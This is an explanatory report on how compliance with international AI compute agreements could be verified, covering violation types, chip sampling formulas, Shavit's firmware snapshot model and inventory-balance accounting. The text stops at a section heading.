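# Detection probability and deterrence in the verification of AI compute agreements

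## What a compute agreement would have to detect

A compute agreement would be a treaty or looser commitment in which states limit the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence (AI) on their territory. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted the text of one and proposed others. States that signed one would want proof that their rivals were complying. The verifier is the foreign government or international agency that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the state it checks. No verifier can expect to find every violation, so governments would have to ask how likely they are to catch a violation of a given size, how soon they would catch it, and whether those odds are good enough to deter a state from cheating.

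### Why the checks fall on chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, as they go. Training requires data, algorithms and "compute", which means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk and carry them across a border. Compute is a physical asset, and Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes it easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

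*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds some practical reasons. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a verifier could follow new chips from the point of production. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability, and it includes a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the draft, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how all of them are used.

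The agreement would probably cap the size of a training run, measured as the total number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip) that go into it. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification concedes that this total is an imperfect proxy for what the finished model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap that looks strict in one year may be loose a few years later. A verifier could then confirm perfect compliance with a cap that no longer prevents anything dangerous. Better detection would not fix this, because the fault would be in the rule itself.

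MIRI recommends tracking chips more than data centres. Many data centres train no AI, and a verifier that watched only the largest buildings would give a cheat a reason to spread the work over many small ones. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, a cheat could hide 20,000 chips in twenty ordinary buildings instead of one conspicuous one.

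### What a violation could be

The chips that an inspected state reports to the verifier are its declared stock. The crudest way to cheat is to remove servers from a data centre while still listing their chips in the inventory. An inspector with access to the building could discover this by counting the chips, given enough time and a way to tell real chips from dummies.

The state could instead leave all its chips in place and run a forbidden training job on them, which counting chips would not detect. It could claim that the chips are only doing inference, which means running finished models for users. This would be hard to refute by looking at the chips, because most chips that do inference can also train. The verifier therefore needs evidence of how the chips are used. MIRI lists activity logs that auditors read later, re-running a share of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust,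 and outside measurements such as power draw. Large-scale training needs very fast links between chips, so it produces traffic patterns that much other work does not, which makes it easier to detect.

A covert project, meaning AI development that a state hides from the verifier, is harder to detect. It runs on chips the state never declared (its undeclared stock), so the verifier has no reported figure to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence a foreign government could still use, along with a way to evade each kind: satellite and infrared images, electricity consumption, customs records, suspicious payments and whistleblowers. A state could put the data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water, buy chips through shell companies, or use older chips. An honest state can't easily clear itself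 either, because it can show inspectors the chips it has but can't show them that no others exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly. A verifier has to establish that the declared uses of chips are compliant, that nothing undeclared is happening in the data centres it knows about, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. In practice the violations overlap. A covert project would be an obvious use for chips missing from the declared stock, so a verifier might detect the same 20,000 chips either as a gap in the accounts or as an unexplained load on the power grid.

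### The state of negotiations

As of early December 2026 no treaty limits compute, and the nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on it in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, together with a channel for reporting AI incidents. In mid-November that channel was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

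The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

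There is more activity outside government, though most of it consists of proposals and pledges. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of such training and produce inference-only chips instead; two of the researchers explain the scheme in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits among developers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named no figure. In early December six American technology companies promised the White House minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and an external auditor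 by the end of December. Their statement, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), mentions no limit on compute.

Verification would need further technical work as well as political will. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but that checks built into chips or attached to them will probably remain possible to circumvent until research has advanced a good deal. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing.

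### An example state

Using a single hypothetical case makes numbers easier to compare. Suppose a state declares 2,000,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a mixed collection of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with the same computing power. A violation could involve 100, 1,000, 20,000 or 100,000 H100e. These could be chips missing from the declared stock, declared chips used for forbidden work, or chips in a covert project.

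To convert chips into training, assume that an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that a developer keeps it at 40% of that speed on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is about ten times the size of the largest that Wasil and colleagues reported for 2024. It takes

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

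and dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the run.

| Size of violation | Share of declared stock | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.005% | 79 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 0.05% | 7.9 years |
| 20,000 H100e | 1% | 145 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 5% | 29 days |

These figures are rounded and depend on assumed inputs. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation when they estimated the cost of training on a newer Nvidia chip, and at that rate the 20,000 chips would need 116 days. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. This underestimates the time for very large clusters, where moving data between chips takes up a larger share of the work. The choice of limit matters more than either assumption, since the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would cut every time in the table to a hundredth.

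Baker and colleagues confine their study to thousands of AI chips running for months, which leaves the 100-chip case outside its scope and the 1,000-chip case at its edge. That seems reasonable with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because 100 chips would take about eighty years to reach it. Misuse of declared chips looks like a bigger problem. By the same arithmetic, the example state could complete a forbidden run in a day and a half if it used its entire declared stock. Efficiency losses at that scale would lengthen the run, but a monthly inspection could still come too late.

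### Detection, false alarms and breakout

Detection probability is the chance that the verifier discovers a violation of a stated size within a stated time. A claim that a system "detects cheating with 90% probability" is meaningless unless it specifies both the size and the time.

The first factor is the size of the violation, since smaller violations are harder to detect. If 100,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks one randomly chosen inventory entry has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a missing chip. If 100 are missing, the chance is 1 in 20,000 for the same work. Remote methods have a similar weakness. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

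The deadline matters just as much. Suppose the verifier has a steady 10% chance each month of discovering a particular covert project. The probability that it has discovered the project after *n* months is 1 − 0.9^*n*, or 10% after one month, 47% after six, 72% after a year and 92% after two years. An official defending the agreement could therefore quote 92% and a critic 10% for the same verifier.

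The deadline for detection depends on the type of violation. Breakout time runs from the start of a violation until the violator has what it wanted. If it wanted one model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the violation began on the first day of training, 20,000 hidden chips give a breakout time of 145 days. A verifier with a 10% chance of detecting the violation each month has a 39% chance of detecting it before then. With 100,000 chips, the breakout time falls to 29 days and the chance of detection to about 10%. A project five times as large should be easier to detect, but the monthly chance would have to rise to about 41% to bring the chance of detection before breakout back to 39%.

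Breakout time is usually longer than training time, because a state that intends to cheat must first acquire chips, find a building for them and connect the power. Each of these steps can expose it. Timely detection means detection early enough for other states to respond before breakout, so discovery on the last day is of little use. Wasil and colleagues similarly say that warning signs should be "early" as well as "reliable", and they define early as before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

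A verifier could reach a detection probability of 100% by accusing every state, so detection probability has to be judged together with the false-alarm probability, the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state. Even if that chance is only 5% for each annual review, a state that never cheats has a 40% chance of at least one wrongful accusation in ten years, assuming the reviews are independent. Accusations are also less believable when cheating is rare. If five of a hundred inspected states cheat, and the verifier flags 90% of cheaters and 5% of compliant states, it would flag on average 4.5 cheaters and 4.75 compliant states. An accusation would then be wrong slightly more often than right. Governments that knew this would hesitate before acting on an accusation, which would use up breakout time.

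### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has operated a compute agreement, so there is no record of how often inspectors catch violations, and the rate has to be estimated from calculations, estimates of chip stocks, and scenario models. Sampling statistics, inventory accounting and the arithmetic of training runs give exact results once the inputs are fixed, but they don't show whether the inputs are realistic. Estimates of the chips held by companies and countries, especially China, partly fill that gap by indicating how well outsiders can count chips before any inspector arrives. Scenario models try to represent a whole covert project, including its buildings, staff and power supply, and to work out when a verifier would notice it. They rely heavily on expert judgement, so they are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting an exact detection date.

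Arms control offers two further sources. The first is official standards, from nuclear safeguards and from American practice in ratifying treaties, which show what governments have demanded of verification. What they got may differ. The second is the record of past violations, which shows who found them, how late, and what happened next. This record is the only direct evidence of how well verification has performed, but it is incomplete because it omits violations that nobody discovered.

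Analysing deterrence also requires game theory. An inspection game models one side's choice of whether to violate and the other's choice of how to inspect. It yields a deterrence threshold, the detection probability above which a state does better by complying than by violating. The mathematics is not especially hard, but the modeller has to estimate what the state would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. There is little agreement on either figure for a technology that some governments expect to decide the balance of power.

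## How many chips inspectors must examine

Inspectors could not often examine all 2,000,000 chips that the example state has declared, but they could find a large violation by examining a random sample. A chip counts as bad if examining it would expose the violation, whether because it is missing, has been tampered with, or holds traces of a forbidden training run. Inspectors catch the state if their sample contains at least one bad chip.

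### The formula

Let v be the share of declared chips that are bad. A randomly chosen chip is good with probability 1 − v. If inspectors choose n chips independently, the probability that all of them are good is (1 − v)^n, so the probability of finding at least one bad chip is

P = 1 − (1 − v)^n.

If 20,000 of the 2,000,000 chips are bad, v is 1%. A sample of 69 chips then gives an even chance of detection, 230 chips give 90% and 459 give 99%. Going from 90% to 99% costs as many chips as reaching 90% in the first place. Solving for n gives the sample that the verifier needs for a chosen detection probability p:

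n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − v).

For a detection probability of 90% and a small v, this is roughly 2.3 ÷ v.

Independent choices could land on the same chip twice. Real inspectors would cross each chip off the list after examining it, which makes the stock finite. With N chips, of which D are bad, the exact probability is

P = 1 − [(N − D) ÷ N] × [(N − D − 1) ÷ (N − 1)] × …,

with one factor for each chip in the sample. Every good chip that inspectors cross off leaves the bad ones slightly more concentrated among the rest, so their odds improve a little with each draw.

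There is a convenient approximation for this case. Each bad chip has a chance of n ÷ N of being in the sample, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n ÷ N)^D. Solving for n again,

n ≈ N × [1 − (1 − p)^(1/D)].

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses this version. Its inspectors often face a store of N similar containers. They divide the quantity whose loss would worry them by the amount in one container to get D, the number of containers a state would have to empty. They write β for 1 − p, the chance of missing the diversion, and set it according to the agency's target detection probability. If a store has 100 containers of 2 kg each and the worrying quantity is 8 kg, D is 4, and inspectors must open 44 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one.

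*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) considers random sampling as a way to find nuclear weapons hidden among satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of the 7,852 Starlink satellites in the paper's catalogue gives a 37% chance of catching a party that has hidden five warheads. The chance would be 41% (1 − 0.9^5) if inspections never missed a warhead. Even then, inspectors would have to examine about 2,900 satellites to reach 90%, because five bad items are hard to find in any large collection.

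The example state's chips are much easier to sample, provided the violation is large.

| Bad chips | Share of declared stock | Sample for 90% detection | Chance that 230 chips reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 45 | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 230 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 4,600 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 45,500 | 1% |

The number of chips inspectors must examine hardly depends on the size of the stock if the share of bad chips stays the same. If 1% are bad, a 90% chance of finding at least one requires examining 205 chips from a stock of 1,000, 228 from a stock of 20,000, and 230 from a stock of two million or two hundred million. For the same reason, pollsters can interview about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

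However, the number of chips a cheat needs doesn't grow with the stock. A project that needs 20,000 chips would use 1% of a stock of two million, and inspectors would have to examine 230 chips. The same project would use only 0.1% of a stock of twenty million, and inspectors would have to examine 2,300. A growing stock therefore makes sampling harder, because the same violation becomes a smaller share of the total.

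If a state has 20,000 bad chips, there is only a 10% chance that all 230 sampled chips will be good. A clean sample does not mean the state is complying with 90% probability, because that probability also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. A state with only 100 bad chips would pass almost every time.

### Inspections that fail, and chips that move

The sample sizes so far apply only if inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise tampering only half the time, each draw exposes the violation with a probability of v × 0.5, and the sample needed when 20,000 chips are bad rises from 230 to 460. In general, inspectors who recognise a share q of the bad chips they examine need to examine about 1 ÷ q times as many chips.

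This works only if the misses are random. If a state tampers with chips in a way that the inspectors' instruments never detect, q is zero and no sample is large enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors test a small number of randomly selected chips at the factory to confirm that they match the agreed design. A small number makes sense there because a backdoor in the design would be in every chip made from it, so inspectors would need only one chip to find it. The hard part would be recognising the backdoor, and testing more identical chips in the same way would not help.

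Inspectors should also take each chip from a different server, because they can't know how the state distributed its bad chips. Data centres mount chips in servers, often eight to a server. Suppose inspectors save effort by opening only 29 servers and examining all eight chips in each, for a total of 232. If the state tampered with whole servers, its 20,000 bad chips fill 2,500 of 250,000 servers, and the inspectors have only a 25% chance of opening one of them. If the state tampered with one chip per server, their chance of finding a bad chip is 91%. Examining one chip from each of 230 servers gives them a 90% chance in either case.

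Travel causes a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose the declared stock is split equally among 100 data centres and all the bad chips are in one of them. Inspectors who visit ten have a 10% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they examine at each. A sample of 230 chips drawn at random from the whole stock would take them to about 90 of the 100 sites. The number of chips in the sample therefore understates the inspectors' work, most of which may be travel.

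Owners could instead send chips to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such a scheme for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The agency would keep a registry of who owns which chip, pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice. An owner who failed to produce a chip would face an investigation or an on-site inspection. The agency could lend a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime. According to the paper, the scheme would likely add only a small fraction to the chip swapping that already takes place.

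Even short notice of which chips will be examined gives a state a chance to hide cheating. Among 230 requested chips, an average of 2.3 would be bad, so a state that learned the serial numbers in advance would have to put right only two or three chips out of 20,000. If it managed this nine times out of ten, the effective share of bad chips would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 2,300 chips. Return requests are well suited to detecting smuggling, because a buyer who has resold a chip abroad can't easily get it back. They are less suited to detecting a covert project, because a government that has moved chips to a hidden building on its own territory could present them to inspectors the next morning. Inspectors would do better to choose the chips after arriving, when nobody can move anything, or to examine something the state can't restore overnight, such as a record on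 the chip of how it has been used.

Repeated visits help because each one gives inspectors another chance to find a continuing violation. The chance of detection depends mostly on the total number of chips examined while the violation lasts. Examining 20 chips a month adds up to 240 in a year, which gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of 20,000 bad chips. But those 20,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. Four monthly visits before then would cover 80 chips and give a 55% chance of detection. To reach 90% by the fourth visit, inspectors would have to examine 58 chips each time.

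### Shavit's model

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines several of these complications in one equation. Under its proposal, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those weights could produce. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Inspectors who later examined the chip would read the hash and ask the owner for the matching weights, along with a record of the data and settings used to produce them. To check whether the record was genuine, they could then re-run parts of the training on hardware that both sides trust.

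The number of chips that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period is

s ≥ {ln(1 − p) ÷ ln[1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))]} × (Tm ÷ T).

The smallest number of chips that could complete the forbidden run is H ÷ aT, where H is the FLOP limit, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. Dividing this number by C, the total number of chips the owner has, gives v, the share of bad chips.

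The next factor, which corresponds to q, is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot, since a chip that saved none is useless to inspectors. If a chip saves an average of f snapshots a day, this chance is 1 − e^(−f·Tm) over a monitoring period of Tm days. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days, which makes the chance 95%. Daily snapshots would reduce the sample by only 5%, and each one interrupts the owner's work. With one snapshot every hundred days, the chance would drop to 26%, and inspectors would need almost four times as many chips.

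The last factor, Tm ÷ T, divides the sample among the monitoring periods in the run. For the example state, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a run lasting a year, the equation gives about 1,530 chips a year, or 126 every 30 days. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed. At the 40% of full speed assumed for the example state, the run would need more chips, so inspectors could find one of them by sampling about 610 chips a year.

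Shavit shows that a cheat gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If a run takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips, a given sample is about a tenth as likely to include one of them, but the inspectors draw ten times as many samples. Across the cases he calculates, stretching a run by up to a hundred times lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips for a shorter time, in the hope that many of them never save a snapshot, makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots ends up on more chips. A government could also have several companies contribute a few chips each, so that an audit of any one company would find very little, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as one.

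A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, twice the limit entered in the model, because snapshots from the second half of such a run are incriminating. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, 20,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take 290 days to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model allows inspectors another 30 days to find the evidence. By then the state would have been over the limit for nearly six months. The verifier can set H to half the legal limit, which restores the intended threshold but doubles the sample. It can also set H to a much smaller fraction and sample continuously to catch a run before it reaches the limit, but inspectors would then have to investigate many legal runs.

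Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a year to have a 90% chance of catching training runs of various sizes, for owners with different numbers of chips. The last three rows are his projections from the research behind Chinchilla.

| Training run | FLOP | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
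| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Model with 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

Inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of all chips every year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Examining 58 chips out of ten million would be enough to catch the largest run in the table.

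Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. He assumed a stock of ten million chips, more than five times that of 2022, with each chip three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would take 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) made a separate rough estimate that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states have accepted for nuclear non-proliferation.

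These estimates date from 2023 but are easy to update. Shavit's equation uses chip speed and the number of chips only as a product, so the sample size depends on the total computing power of the stock. Inspectors need about 2.4 samples a year for every run of size H that the stock could complete in a year at full speed. Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips, so the right-hand column below assumes a stock of 30 million H100e, equal in computing power to Shavit's ten million faster chips. A stock twice as large would double the figures.

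| FLOP limit | Samples a year, example state | Samples a year, 30 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1,500 | 23,000 |
| 10^25 | 15,000 | 230,000 |
| 10^24 | 150,000 | 2.3 million |

At 1,000 chips per inspector, the world would need 23 inspectors for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 2,300 for the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Governments will want to lower the limit as algorithms improve, and every tenfold reduction multiplies the number of inspectors needed by ten. The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, since nobody has done this job.

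The bigger doubts are about what inspectors could learn from a chip. Shavit acknowledges that there is no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers find one. Forgeries can still fool the methods for proving that a training record is genuine, and he leaves a secure method to future work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, doubts that rival states will trust each other's chips. He instead proposes attaching simple recording devices to the network cables of data centres and having the verifier check a random selection of the recorded work. The sampling formulas for chips also apply to those records.

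### Whether one catch is enough

All of these calculations treat finding one bad chip as enough. That makes sense if the inspected state is what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary, one that wants to cheat but only if it can keep appearing honest. Shavit and Cankaya both make this assumption. Cankaya argues that random sampling "only needs to catch a single instance of cheating", while a cheater has to stay hidden every time. The verifier therefore doesn't need complete coverage, as long as the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm it would do to the state exceeds what the state expects to gain from cheating.

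Cankaya would use AI "inspector agents" to judge whether recorded work broke the rules, but these would also flag a good deal of innocent work. Readers who discussed the draft objected that a cheat could pass off its violations as more false alarms. If it kept a violation small enough to blend in, it would not have to avoid the sample. The verifier might also get used to dismissing alarms over time.

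False flags can greatly increase the number of chips inspectors must examine. Suppose that examining a good chip produces a false flag once in 200 times, and that inspectors cannot determine whether a flag is genuine. Any single flag could then be an error, so they have to judge whether there are more flags than errors would explain. If they want to accuse a compliant state no more than 5% of the time, a 90% chance of detecting 20,000 bad chips requires a sample of about 800 instead of 230. The same chance of detecting 1,000 bad chips requires about 180,000 instead of 4,600. In a sample that large, inspectors would expect 900 flags from a compliant state and 990 from one with 1,000 bad chips.

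False flags do much less damage if inspectors can investigate and resolve each flag. In a sample of 4,600 chips, they would have about 23 false flags to work through, which is tedious but possible, and one confirmed violation would again be enough. The claim that a single catch is enough is therefore strong for physical facts that a second team can check, such as whether the chip with the requested serial number is present or a seal is broken. It is much weaker for judgements about what a computation was for, because the second opinion may be as uncertain as the first.

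Cankaya calls this difficulty the attribution problem. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A state has less to fear if it knows it can blame a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. He does not yet have such a procedure and asks readers for suggestions.

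### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. If the example state also keeps 100,000 undeclared chips and uses only those for its covert project, none of the declared chips are bad, so inspectors would find nothing even if they examined all 2,000,000 of them perfectly.

Shavit proposes a directory of who owns every AI chip. Governments would monitor the factories able to make sufficiently advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. They would track each chip through cutting and packaging to its first owner, and owners would then report every sale or loss. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Random inspections would help keep the directory accurate, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About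 AI Development* rates factory inspections, including inventory audits, as feasible within a year, and describes a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build.

That covers new chips better than old ones. Shavit conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might not be able to locate many of them. Because of these chips, the system can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size. Scher and colleagues accept a similar gap in their draft treaty, which would require states to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales and notice new clusters, but not to register every chip. They expect few chips to be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. They suggest that states could declare their chips in stages, with data centres of more than 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those of more than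 10,000 in the following thirty, so a site with 20,000 chips would not have to be declared in the first ten days.

Even a directory that included 95% of the example state's chips would omit about 100,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A state that intended to cheat would use those chips rather than the declared ones. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although other states discovered the weapons programmes, or the states running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. The agency now depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find secret facilities.

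## How accounting errors hide missing chips

Inspectors can't sample a chip that nobody has declared. But a verifier that knows how many chips a state has acquired can still notice that some are missing, by comparing how many the state should have with how many inspectors find. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium and uranium. Bookkeeping errors also create differences between the expected and actual counts, so a state can hide a diversion among them.

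### The inventory balance

An inventory balance covers one place, such as a plant, over one period, usually a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives it as

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Receipts include anything the plant produced, and shipments include waste and recorded losses. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments is the amount that should be there according to the books. The closing stock is what the operator finds in a physical stocktaking, which inspectors then check. Subtracting the closing stock from the book amount gives a positive result if material is missing and a negative one if there is more than there should be.

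The same calculation works for a country's chips. Suppose the example state began the year with 1,700,000 H100e, acquired 400,000, and exported or scrapped 60,000. It should now have 2,040,000. If inspectors count 2,000,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. They could be in a hidden data centre, but the verifier could also have overestimated deliveries, or nobody may have recorded a few truckloads of broken servers. To decide whether the gap is suspicious, the verifier needs to know how large a gap an honest state would typically show.

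### The smallest detectable diversion

We assume that the gaps in an honest state's accounts follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard error, σ, measures the curve's width, and about two-thirds of honest gaps are smaller than σ in either direction. If σ is 2% of the example state's stock, or 40,000 H100e, the gap above is unremarkable, because an honest state would show a shortfall at least that large about one year in six.

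The verifier has to choose a gap above which it will raise an alarm. If it wants a false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm level must be 1.645σ, or 65,800 H100e, because honest gaps exceed that level 5% of the time. Now suppose that the state diverts M chips. The bell curve keeps its shape but moves, so that it is centred on M. For a 90% chance that the gap exceeds the alarm level, M has to be 1.282σ above it. The smallest detectable diversion is therefore

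M = (z for false alarms + z for misses) × σ = (1.645 + 1.282) × σ ≈ 2.93σ,

where each z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the chosen probability. For the example state, M is about 117,000 H100e. A state that takes fewer chips than this is not sure to escape, but its chance of being caught is less than 90%.

| Standard error | Smallest detectable diversion | Time for that many chips to train with 10^26 FLOP | Chance of detecting 20,000 missing H100e |
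|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 117,000 | 25 days | 13% |
| 1% | 58,500 | 49 days | 26% |
| 0.5% | 29,300 | 99 days | 64% |
| 0.1% | 5,900 | 16 months | nearly 100% |

The 13% in the top row is barely better than the 5% chance of accusing a state that has taken nothing.

A verifier could catch smaller diversions by tolerating more false alarms. Lyman (2005) argues for this in the nuclear case in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that people who had accepted stricter airport security after the 11 September 2001 attacks would also accept more false alarms over plutonium. The formula suggests a modest benefit. Raising the false-alarm probability from 5% to 20% lowers the smallest detectable diversion from 117,000 to 85,000 H100e, whereas halving the standard error lowers it to 58,500.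 The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability, which would raise the smallest detectable diversion to 144,000 H100e.

### Why countable chips still produce errors

Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid, so operators have to estimate its quantity from volumes and samples. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in such a plant's material balance, and 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers. For nuclear material that also comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero. Any other result indicates a problem, perhaps a clerical mistake, that inspectors should investigate. The agency doesn't apply its statistical test to such stocks.

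A verifier with a complete register of serial numbers could work in the same way, and would know exactly which chips it could not find. An error of 2% applies to a verifier without such a register, whose inspectors can count the chips in front of them almost perfectly but don't know how many there should be.

A government may not know how many chips are in its country, for several reasons. A chip maker's sales records may end with a server manufacturer or distributor in another country. Owners resell chips, sometimes across borders. Chips fail, and data centres throw them away. A domestic factory may also produce more than it records. If a factory starts 500,000 chips a year and 74% of them work, but it reports that only 70% work, 20,000 good chips appear in its records as rejects.

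Converting different chip models into H100e adds another error. If the state has 400,000 chips of a model that the verifier counts as 2.5 H100e each, and the right figure is 2.4, the verifier's estimate is 40,000 H100e too high even if no chips are missing. The verifier can mostly avoid this error by keeping a separate account for each model, in whole chips, and converting only the missing ones. It can't do this if it has to infer the number of chips from a company's revenue or a country's total computing power.

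The following error budget for the example state uses invented figures, but it shows how such errors combine.

| Source of error | Assumed standard error, H100e |
|---|---|
| Sales and import records | 30,000 |
| Resale | 15,000 |
| Failed and scrapped chips | 15,000 |
| Unrecorded production | 10,000 |
| Conversion between models | 10,000 |
| All together, if independent | 39,400 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. Eliminating the two errors of 10,000 would reduce the total to 36,700, but halving the error in the sales records would reduce it to 29,600. If all the errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 80,000, and the smallest detectable diversion would be 234,000 H100e.

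Accounting errors could easily hide missing chips, because the inspected state supplies some of the figures. The IAEA warns that unless inspectors verify entries such as waste and discards, an operator can adjust them to make the balance come out at any value it likes. A state could use scrapped chips in the same way. If it wanted to divert 20,000 chips, it could report that they had burned out, and the gap in the accounts would disappear. The verifier would therefore have to see the dead chips, and preferably destroy them.

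A state could also divert chips without falsifying anything, relying on σ being large enough to hide the loss. Or it could keep listing the missing chips as present. The balance would then close, and only the random inspections described in the previous section could expose the lie, so the verifier needs inspections as well as the balance.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

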